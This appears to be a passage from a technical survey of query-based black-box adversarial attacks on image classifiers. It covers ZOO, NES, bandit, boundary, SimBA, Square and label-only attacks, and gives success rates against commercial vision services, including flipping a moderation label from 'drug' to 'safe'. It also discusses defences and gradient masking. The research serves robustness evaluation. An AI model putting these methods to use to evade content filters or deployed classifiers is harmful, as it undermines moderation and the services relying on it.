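On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images of digits, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 98.9% of targeted ones. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 100% and 96.8%. The average $\ell_2$ change in the targeted CIFAR-10 attacks was 0.399, close to the white-box attack's 0.380, but ZOO took about four minutes per attack and the white-box attack took ten seconds. Targeted substitute attacks with Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded only 26.74% of the time on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10, even though Chen and colleagues gave the substitute the same architecture as the target model, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

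On Inception-v3, 88.9% of untargeted attacks succeeded within 1,500 iterations. The average $\ell_2$ change was about three times that of the white-box attack. Each iteration uses 128 × 2 = 256 queries, so 1,500 iterations use 384,000 queries. This is fewer than one full two-sided gradient estimate over the original pixels would need, but enough to update each of the 3,072 grid values about 62 times.

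Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case: a bagel image on which the untargeted attack had failed, with "grand piano" as the target because its score was so low. The search ran for 20,000 iterations, or about 5.1 million queries, and took about 260 minutes. "Grand piano" first became the top label at iteration 15,227, after 3.9 million queries, and the remaining iterations made the perturbation smaller. The attack failed without the gradual enlargement of the grid, and it took about 2,200 more iterations to succeed without importance sampling. The test used a single image, so it shows that a hard targeted attack was possible but not how often one would work.

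Attacking small images with ZOO did not take fewer queries than attacking large ones. Bhagoji and colleagues put the number at about 1.5 million per MNIST image and 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues repeated the small-image attacks with up to nine values of $c$ to find the least visible perturbation. They considered this too demanding for Inception-v3 and fixed $c$ at 10.

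*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) replaced ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates with an RGE. It used a single random direction per step until the attack first succeeded, then averaged over more directions to make the change less visible. It also searched in a smaller space, using either interpolation or an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The attack needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

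Bhagoji and colleagues also used finite differences, but changed pixel values in random groups of eight. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of queries for an untargeted attack from 61,440 to 7,680, while the success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. Against Clarifai's filter for indecent images, the grouped attack succeeded on 20 of 21 pictures, with around 200 queries each. On Clarifai's content moderation model, 197 queries changed the top label of a picture of drugs and a syringe from "drug" to "safe".

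### The NES attack under three kinds of access

Ilyas and colleagues used random directions from the start. Their attack takes its name from natural evolution strategies (NES), but it keeps the spread fixed, so its estimate is a two-sided RGE. It draws $n$ Gaussian vectors $u_i$ and queries a pair of images for each:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

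$P$ is the probability of the chosen class and $\sigma=0.001$ is the smoothing parameter. The attack then takes a signed, projected step:

$$x\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, $\eta=0.01$, according to the sign of its entry in $\hat g$. Of all steps that change no value by more than $\eta$, this one has the largest component along $\hat g$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value more than $\varepsilon=0.05$ from the original back to that limit. A momentum term also carries over part of the earlier gradient estimates.

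*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports that the default settings use 100 queries, or 50 pairs, per estimate. By the formula in the previous section, the cosine between such an estimate and the gradient on Inception-v3 is typically only 0.014.

Ilyas and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ImageNet images a random target class and attacked Inception-v3 with access to all its scores. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed for a single one-sided CGE over all the pixels.

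In their second setting, the attacker saw only the top label and its score. An attacker who started from the original image would not see the target class's score, so the attack starts from a picture that already belongs to the target class. It then alternates between moving this picture as close to the original as it can without losing the target label, and raising the target's score so that the picture can move closer again. For example, a photograph of a dog gradually becomes a photograph of skiers that the model still labels "dog". The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

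When the model returns only a label, small changes to the image usually leave that label unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how well the target label survives random noise. They added small random noise to the image 50 times, asked for the label each time, and used the fraction of copies that received the target label as the score. If 40 of the 50 copies keep the target label, the image is probably further inside the target class's region than one for which only 30 do. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. This is 54 times the median when the top score is visible, roughly as expected when each score takes 50 queries to replace. Later label-only attacks and random-search attacks avoid much of this extra querying.

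The costs in the table use Clarifai's rate of \$2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. They are only for comparison, since all the attacks ran on a local copy of Inception-v3.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | What the attacker sees | Success | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted | All scores | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 | \$920 |
| ZOO, targeted | All scores | One hard image | 5.1 million | \$12,300 |
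| NES, targeted | All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) | \$22 |
| NES, targeted | Top label and score | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) | \$110 |
| NES, targeted | Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million (median) | \$6,500 |

The ZOO and NES rows are not directly comparable because ZOO minimizes the $\ell_2$ change over a set number of iterations, while NES stops when it succeeds within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The bagel image was also harder to attack than a typical one. NES still used far fewer queries, even though its attacks were targeted and the ZOO attack with the lower query count was not.

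Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the Google Cloud Vision service, which showed only its top few scores. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their other tests. They published one such image, and Juuti and colleagues estimate that making it took about 20,000 queries. By March 2019 the image no longer fooled the service, which Google had retrained.

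### Gradient priors and the bandit attack

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) asked whether a better estimator could reduce the number of queries further. They treated each measured slope along a direction $A_i$ as a linear equation that gives the value of $A_i\cdot g$, where $g$ is the unknown gradient. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The least-squares method chooses the shortest one. If every direction is equally likely beforehand, no other estimate from the same measurements has a better expected alignment with $g$.

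They proved that the NES estimate comes close to the least-squares estimate when there are far fewer measurements than variables. Their explicit bound is too loose to be useful for ImageNet. For 100 queries, it limits the gap between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to $\frac54\|g\|^2$, but the gap can never exceed $\|g\|^2$. The conclusion still holds because random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, which leaves least squares very little overlap to correct. With 100 directions, the typical cosines of the two methods differ by only about one part in 5,000. An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient therefore has almost nothing to gain from a better formula, and improvement has to come from prior knowledge, or "priors".

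Ilyas and colleagues identified two useful regularities in the gradients. The image changes only slightly between steps of an attack, and the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. Averaging the entries within each square tile gave a vector that still pointed in much the same direction as the original gradient. Their attack used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduced the number of values to estimate by a factor of about 36. ZOO's coarse grid had already relied on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, although Chen and colleagues presented it only as a way to reduce the number of variables.

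They also checked whether the gradients were sparse, which would have let an attacker recover them from few measurements. They expressed the gradients in individual pixels, wavelets and principal components, but a small number of terms didn't hold most of the gradient in any of these forms.

To use the priors, they borrowed from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the payoff of that action. The attack keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient. In each round it draws a random vector $u$, tests the directions $v+\rho u$ and $v-\rho u$ with one query each, and moves $v$ towards the one that raised the loss more. In the $\ell_2$ version, the update is

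$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L\big(x+\mu(v+\rho u)\big)-L\big(x+\mu(v-\rho u)\big)}{\rho\mu}\,u$$

where $\rho$ sets how far the test directions lie from $v$, and $\mu$ is the smoothing parameter. The image then takes a step along $v$. For small steps, the fraction is close to $2\,u\cdot g$, so every round adds an ordinary one-direction estimate to $v$. The plain NES estimate discards its measurements after each step, whereas $v$ accumulates them over the whole attack. This works because the gradient changes slowly. To use the similarity of neighbouring pixels, the attack stores one value of $v$ per tile and colour.

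The researchers compared the methods in untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. For Inception-v3 under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, NES failed on 22.2% of images and used 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. The bandit attack with both priors failed on 4.6% and used 1,117 queries. With only the memory of earlier steps, it failed on 11.6% and used 1,781.

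That last average is higher than the one for NES only because it includes harder images on which NES had failed. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 1,735 queries, compared with 1,214 for the bandit attack with memory alone and 703 with both priors. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on another classifier, VGG16, the bandit attack failed more often than NES, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%, although the researchers had tuned the settings only for Inception-v3.

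### Why attacks on single images suit zeroth-order methods

These query counts are far below the 26.8 million that the general theory gives for matching 100 exact gradient steps on an Inception-v3 input. The median for the NES attack is more than 2,000 times smaller. ZO optimization had no comparable success in training during this period. *DeepZero* (2023) still describes it as limited mainly to relatively small problems, such as attacks on individual samples.

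Part of the explanation is that the number of variables an attacker must handle depends on the image, not on the size of the model. The attacker can reduce that number to a few thousand by using a coarse grid or tiles. Someone training a network can reduce the number of variables only by choosing in advance which weights, or which combinations of weights, may change.

A rough direction is also good enough for an attack. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a single signed step on 1,000 ImageNet images. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values the correct gradient sign and set the rest to plus or minus at random. The step made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. About half the random signs were correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all signs were correct. Each wrong sign cancels a correct one on average, which leaves about 20% of the gain from an exact signed step.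 This is apparently often enough, because an exact step of that size is more than most images need.

Even this rough direction is much better than a typical ZO estimate. If the loss is nearly linear over the step, a signed step using an estimate achieves a fraction of the exact gradient's gain roughly equal to the cosine between the estimate and the gradient. That fraction is about 1.4% for the NES estimate with 50 pairs, so the attack needs many steps. Reaching 20% in one step would take about 128 random directions for a CIFAR-10 image and 11,000 for an Inception-v3 input. It would take about 290 million for a model with seven billion weights, and training needs thousands of steps.

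Images also have a structure that an attacker can use without knowing anything about the model. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, so their gradients are similar. Weights have no equally simple arrangement. Swapping two hidden units in a fully connected layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a weight's position in the matrix gives little information about its gradient. Successive gradients can be similar in training too, but each step normally uses a new batch of examples, which changes the gradient even if the weights have hardly moved.

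An attack can stop as soon as the label changes, which usually happens early. In the bagel attack, the piano's final score was only just over 0.6%, which was enough because every other class scored less. In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues compare attack algorithms partly by the number of queries before the first success. Training has no comparable stopping point, because the loss has to fall across a whole dataset and stay low. The search must continue into the late stage, where the gradient is small and noise from the choice of batch makes up more of each measurement.

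Finally, a perturbation only has to work on one image and one fixed model, and if the search fails, the attacker can often try a different image. The function also stays the same from query to query unless the service adds noise, so a difference between two scores comes almost entirely from the change in the image. Training, by contrast, has to find weights that work on images the model has never seen, and the loss on a batch is a noisy substitute for the loss on those images. A weight change that corrects one image can also cause errors on others.

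The attacker has to query the target again for every new image. At the NES median, targeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures would take about 115 million queries. Papernot and colleagues needed only 6,400 to train a substitute that they then used on 10,000 digits, although their task was far easier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that substitutes become more attractive as the number of images grows. Juuti and colleagues combined the two approaches, taking gradients from a group of public models and using queries to the target mainly to check progress. This reduced the number of queries for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision from an estimated 20,000 to about 500.

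## 2017–2026: attacks that see only labels, and attacks by random search

When a classifier returns only a label, a finite difference usually gives a slope of zero, because the label changes only at the decision boundary. For example, a small change to the input that lowers the score for "dog" from 0.80 to 0.7999 still leaves the label "dog". *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's problem as minimizing a step function, which a gradient-based optimizer cannot do.

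The label-only version of the NES attack got around this by checking the model's labels for noisy copies of each image, which took millions of queries. Most later label-only attacks start from an image that the model already gets wrong and search along the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label.

### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which is a random walk. An untargeted attack starts from an image of random noise, and a targeted one starts from any image of the target class. At each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original photograph the same. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It discards any move that restores the correct label.

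The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Over a short enough distance the decision boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the sideways steps are too long.

Some geometry shows why this is slow. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point to the original is at distance $D^*$, and the search has reached a boundary point at distance $D$. A random sideways step mostly runs parallel to the boundary. Only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, at most, leads away from the boundary, and this is what makes room for a move towards the original. A longer sideways step does not help beyond a certain point, because the path curves around the original and back towards the boundary. With the best step length, a fairly lucky draw (about one in six) lets the image move closer by a fraction of roughly

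$$\frac{(D/D^*)^2-1}{2d}$$

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528. The fraction is 3.3% when the image is at 100 times the minimum distance, 0.03% at 10 times and 0.001% at twice. The attack therefore improves quickly at first and then very slowly.

In a targeted attack, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one that people would clearly see as a cat, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. Running the untargeted attack to convergence on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, took 1.2 million queries on average. The final changes to the images were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but one of those, Carlini and Wagner's, needed only 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

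Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services that recognized brands and celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. The services were harder to fool than the ImageNet models, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng and colleagues turned the step function into a smoother one by changing the variable. Instead of searching over images, their attack searches over directions $\theta$ from the original image $x_0$, and measures how far it can go in each direction before the label changes:

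$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{r>0:\ \text{the label of } x_0+r\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{is wrong}\Big\}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, both 0 in the original, and a model gives the wrong label whenever $a+2b\ge 2$. Along the direction $(1,0)$ the label changes at distance 2, and along $(0,1)$ it changes at distance 1. The best direction is $(1,2)$, where the distance is shortest, about 0.89. The attacker finds each distance by binary search. If the label is wrong at distance 4, ten queries that each halve the remaining interval locate the boundary to within 0.004.

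The distance usually varies continuously with the direction, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with an RGE. This also works on models that have no gradient, such as collections of decision trees. However, computing each distance takes a whole binary search.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these searches by checking only whether the boundary is closer or farther in a new direction. In the example, the boundary along $(0,1)$ is at distance 1. To test the direction $(0.1,1)$, the attacker queries the point at distance 1 along it, which is about $(0.0995,\,0.995)$. There $a+2b\approx2.09$, so the label is wrong and the boundary must be closer in this direction. This single query therefore gives the sign of the slope. The attack repeats this for many random directions, typically 200, and adds them up, each with the plus or minus sign found by its query.

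Discarding the size of each slope does surprisingly little harm. A result that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove for $q$ directions at right angles to one another gives a typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of

$$\cos\approx\sqrt{\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1}{d}}$$

With 200 directions and an image of 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.022. Exact slopes along the same directions would give 0.027. The signs alone therefore achieve 80% of that alignment using one query per direction, while measuring each exact slope would require a binary search.

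HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) uses the same kind of information at a single point. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, then uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between the two images. It nudges that point in many random directions and checks the label each time. About half the nudges land on the wrong-label side. Adding those and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack steps in that direction, further into the wrong-label region, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point nearer the original.

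Xu and colleagues compared these methods in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, another ImageNet classifier. After 2,000 queries, the average $\ell_2$ change was 44.5 for HopSkipJump and 48.2 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, it was 11.7 for HopSkipJump and 8.8 for Sign-OPT. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 44.5 is about 22 brightness levels out of 255 per colour channel in each pixel, and 8.8 is about 4.

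### SimBA and Square Attack

Random search can also be effective when the attacker sees scores. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, an attack written in under 20 lines of code. SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by 0.2. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries lowering the value by 0.2, and if that fails too, it picks another value. It never picks the same value twice, so after $T$ kept changes the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation is exactly $0.2\sqrt T$. A perturbation of size 4 contains 400 changes.

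A second version, SimBA-DCT, adds or subtracts a faint wave pattern across the whole image instead of changing one value. It starts with the broadest waves. On a test image given to ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for changing a single pixel value.

Guo and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The rows below are all for ResNet-50. The comparison uses the average $\ell_2$ change rather than one fixed $\varepsilon$. The figures for the Boundary Attack and Cheng and colleagues' attack come from earlier papers.

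| Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Average $\ell_2$ change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| NES | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The Boundary Attack's figure is a tenth of the 1.2 million mentioned earlier because the earlier run continued until the image stopped improving. The NES figure probably makes the method look worse than it is, because Guo and colleagues ran it with default settings and it was designed for $\ell_\infty$ limits. It averaged far fewer queries in the $\ell_\infty$ tests in the previous section.

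SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision. It removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries per image, which cost \$7.50 at Google's price.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a whole patch of the image at a time. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it shifts each colour channel within a randomly placed square up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search goes from coarse to fine (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous $\ell_\infty$ attack.

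### Why well-shaped guesses can beat gradient estimates

SimBA resembles gradient estimation. If the loss were linear, every change it kept would have the sign indicated by the gradient for that pixel value, and the changes would add up to the same kind of sign-based estimate that Sign-OPT makes. But each change SimBA tests is also a possible step, and it usually keeps one after one or two queries. NES uses about 100 queries on test images that it discards before taking one step.

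The changes are also large, so rounding and noise matter less than in a finite-difference estimate. A shift of 0.2 in a pixel value, or of $\varepsilon$ across a whole square, usually has a clear effect on the score, and the attacker only needs to know whether the score went up or down.

Square Attack also benefits from the shape of its guesses. When a loss is linear, the best perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ limit moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down. Square Attack saves queries by trying only perturbations of roughly this form. The squares exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the loss has the same slope at all 100 pixels of a 10 × 10 patch, so that shifting any one of them changes the loss by 1 unit. Shifting them all together changes it by 100 units, while shifting each one up or down at random typically changes it by only 10, because most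 of the effects cancel.

A badly chosen shape can make the search worse. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, SimBA-DCT failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, apparently because no combination of broad waves would work, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. On small CIFAR-10 images, the waves needed an average of 353 queries, compared with 322 for single pixels.

Saving the resulting images as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, can also weaken the attack. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) made pictures of cats that a classifier labelled "dog", then saved them as JPEGs. The classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05 for only 2% of SimBA's images and 15% of Square Attack's.

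### Label-only attacks by 2026

Recent label-only attacks use the same ideas. RayS (2020) searches only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, then reverses them in large blocks, then in smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. ADBA (2024) avoids most of the binary searches by testing two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker does not need to locate either boundary exactly.

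*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improved the starting direction. DPAttack divides the original image into small blocks and measures how much each wave pattern varies from block to block. It then draws a random pattern with the same mix of waves and keeps only the sign of each value. This takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the median $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting point and 0.533 for RayS's. To avoid breaking up the pattern, DPAttack then flips the signs of runs of neighbouring values that share a sign.

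The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack fooled ResNet-50 within a given number of queries. All four attacks are untargeted, use only the model's predicted label, and may change an image by at most 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. The DPAttack results are for the version that adjusts its block size to each image.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
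|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Another version of DPAttack, with a fixed block size, succeeded on 20.5% of the images within five queries. A search can learn little about 150,000 pixel values from five labels, so almost any perturbation with the right texture must have been enough on those images. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier fails easily than that the search is good.

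The researchers also tested four commercial image-labelling services with the same limit of 0.05. DPAttack changed the top label on 100% of images for Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, using about 20 queries on average. ADBA's success rates, in the same order, were 83%, 53%, 65% and 33%. At the price Guo and colleagues paid Google, 20 queries would cost three cents. However, any new top label counted as a success, and these services use many overlapping labels, so even a change from "dog" to "puppy" would count.

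### Attacking a large model through its text output

A larger model does not give the attacker more variables to adjust, and label-only attacks also work on some large models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues fooled a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 78.5% of images within 1,000 queries.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried a similar search on DeepSeek-OCR, a large model that transcribes images of pages. The attacker sees only the transcription, which has no fixed set of labels and so no single decision boundary. The researchers scored how much of each new transcription matched the original one, from 1 for identical texts to 0 for texts with nothing in common. A long text can change gradually, so this access is in one respect richer than a label because it gives the attacker a graded signal, although the researchers describe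 it as even more limited.

The attack estimates a gradient from four random directions, takes a step and repeats this up to 20 times, using at most 181 queries per page. The researchers counted a match of 0.05 or less as success, and none of the nine pages in their main untargeted test reached it. Attempts to make the model write a chosen text also failed. The most striking result was on a demonstration page outside the main test, where the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and the match fell to 0.057. The researchers had not yet compared the attack with random noise, so even this result may reflect ordinary sensitivity to small changes in the image.

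Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step does not depend on the size of the image, but each step follows the gradient less closely as the image grows. A page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so four directions give a typical cosine of 0.001 with the gradient. The search used few queries but still had many variables, because it did not use a coarse grid or patches to reduce their number.

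Researchers have also used gradient-free search to test the safeguards of language models.

### Models trained to resist attack

Nearly all the success rates so far come from models not trained to resist adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the minimization over weights that Mądry and colleagues combined with an inner attack, lowers them. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one adversarially, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. On the normal model, 11 of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time. On the adversarially trained model, the most successful attack, Square Attack, succeeded 16% of the time.

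Larger models with more elaborate adversarial training resisted the attacks even better. Against the strongest model, Square Attack succeeded 8.7% of the time, and every other attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. Even when Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the query budget for two attacks that combine queries with substitute models, both did far worse than on the normal model.

Adversarial examples still exist for these models. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that mostly uses exact gradients, succeeded on 44% of images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Square Attack therefore failed on most of the images where a stronger attack could succeed. Adversarial training appears to make adversarial examples both rarer and harder to find without gradients.

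The newest label-only attacks have only partly narrowed this gap. With up to 1,000 queries, the two versions of DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on about half the images, compared with 45% for ADBA and 10.5% for HopSkipJump. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, no attack succeeded on more than 22.5% of the images.

A success rate near 100% on an undefended model mainly shows that the decision boundary is close to most images. It can be used to rank attacks by speed, but it is a poor predictor of how well they would work on a hardened system. The results on commercial services suggest that at least some were still as easy to fool in 2026 as undefended research models.

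### Comparison with transfer attacks

Transfer attacks, which use images made on a substitute model, can work very well against a normally trained target. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, a transfer attack called LGV fooled the normally trained ResNet-50 on 90% of images without querying it, but succeeded on only 2.9% when the target was adversarially trained.

Part of the problem is the choice of substitute. Against the most robust target, an attack called GHOST succeeded 0.5% of the time with a normal substitute and 8.2% with an adversarially trained one. Against a normal target, switching to the adversarially trained substitute lowered success from 49% to 18%. The attacker therefore has to guess how the target was trained, whereas Square Attack needs no substitute. These results fit an earlier one in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), where images made on six models,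 some of them adversarially trained, fooled another adversarially trained model more than 40% of the time. That test allowed a change of 16 brightness levels, four times the limit that Djilani and colleagues used.

Combining the two approaches can save many queries. Xu and colleagues added gradients from substitute models to the random directions in their label-only attack. In untargeted tests on Inception-v4, two substitutes reduced the average $\ell_2$ change after 2,000 queries from 46.6 to 9.9, smaller than HopSkipJump achieved with 10,000. On a version of CLIP, the share of images altered within a fixed $\ell_2$ limit after 10,000 queries rose from 31% to 79%.

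Substitutes helped much less in targeted attacks, where the gradients toward a chosen class differ more between models. On Inception-v4, the best targeted result after 20,000 queries was an average change of 7.4, from a version that used no substitute and drew its random directions from a coarse 56 × 56 pixel grid. Adding one substitute to that version raised the average change to 7.8, and adding two raised it to 8.3.

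## 2018–2026: defences that hide gradients, alter scores or watch queries

Gradient-free attacks are also useful for testing defences. A researcher who owns a model can compute its exact gradients, which usually give a stronger attack. But some defences make the gradients useless without making the model more robust, and an attack that relies only on output values can expose them.

### Gradient masking

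Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing an image to a classifier. Both 0.42 and 0.43 become 0.4, so a tiny change to the input leaves the output the same. The gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it never changes the image. The classifier itself is as easy to fool as before. Raising the pixel from 0.42 to 0.52 changes the rounded value to 0.5, and an attacker who compares the scores at those two points learns which way to change the pixel.

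Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a defender can remove a model's gradient, for example by returning only the top class, without removing any adversarial examples. Masking can also happen by accident. Training a network against a weak, single-step attack may make its gradient less useful to that attack instead of making the network more robust.

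Masking is easy to miss because of how researchers measure robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testers can't try every perturbation, so they run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the reported figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If 60 of 100 images have adversarial examples and the attack finds them for only 25, the tester reports 75% when the true figure is 40%.

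Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack $A$ as the corresponding gap in the loss:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,A)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the average loss when every image receives its worst possible perturbation, and $\hat L(\theta,A)$ is the average loss under the perturbations that $A$ finds. Nobody can compute the gap between them exactly, but if a second attack produces a higher average loss than $A$, the gap must be greater than zero.

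### The SPSA evaluation

For their second attack, Uesato and colleagues often used SPSA, Spall's two-query estimator from 1992, averaged over a batch of random directions. They also tried NES and ZOO, and thought the choice of gradient-free method mattered little. The table compares their results with those from the strongest kind of test each defence had previously passed, which Uesato and colleagues reran under standard conditions.

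| Defence | Data and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Accuracy, earlier test | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% or less | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | About 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Gradients through denoiser and classifier |
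| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend is the clearest case of gradient masking. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable according to a separate model of natural images. This adjustment is a long optimization, and gradients shrink to almost nothing when propagated back through all its steps. SPSA doesn't need those gradients because it treats the adjustment and the classifier as one function and compares its outputs. Each query has to run the whole optimization, so the attack required a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer search would find more adversarial examples.

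The guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans up an image before classification, failed for a different reason. Its gradient is usable, but earlier testers had made their adversarial images on the classifier alone, and the denoiser then removed the perturbations. Its developers had used it to win a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Uesato and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero without a gradient-free method, by computing gradients through both networks together.

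Adversarial training held up better against SPSA than against the gradient attack. Only 0.2% of images resisted the gradient attack but not SPSA. This is expected when gradients are informative. An attacker with exact gradients can also use SPSA, so the gradient attack must be missing something if SPSA does better. Masking is less likely when SPSA does worse, but both attacks may still have missed adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues called their result on adversarial training "far from conclusive".

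They also noted that a defender who hides gradients can no longer use adversarial training, the main known way of making a model more robust. Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every batch of images, and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude too slow for that.

Other researchers adopted the same check. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) used SPSA to test whether a new classifier design was robust only because its gradients were obscured. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein included a gradient-free check in AutoAttack, which runs three attacks that use exact gradients and Square Attack, the random search that changes square patches. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is usually weaker than the other three on a model with informative gradients,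 but it doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a model that seems robust only because its gradients are hidden.

### Random noise in the answers

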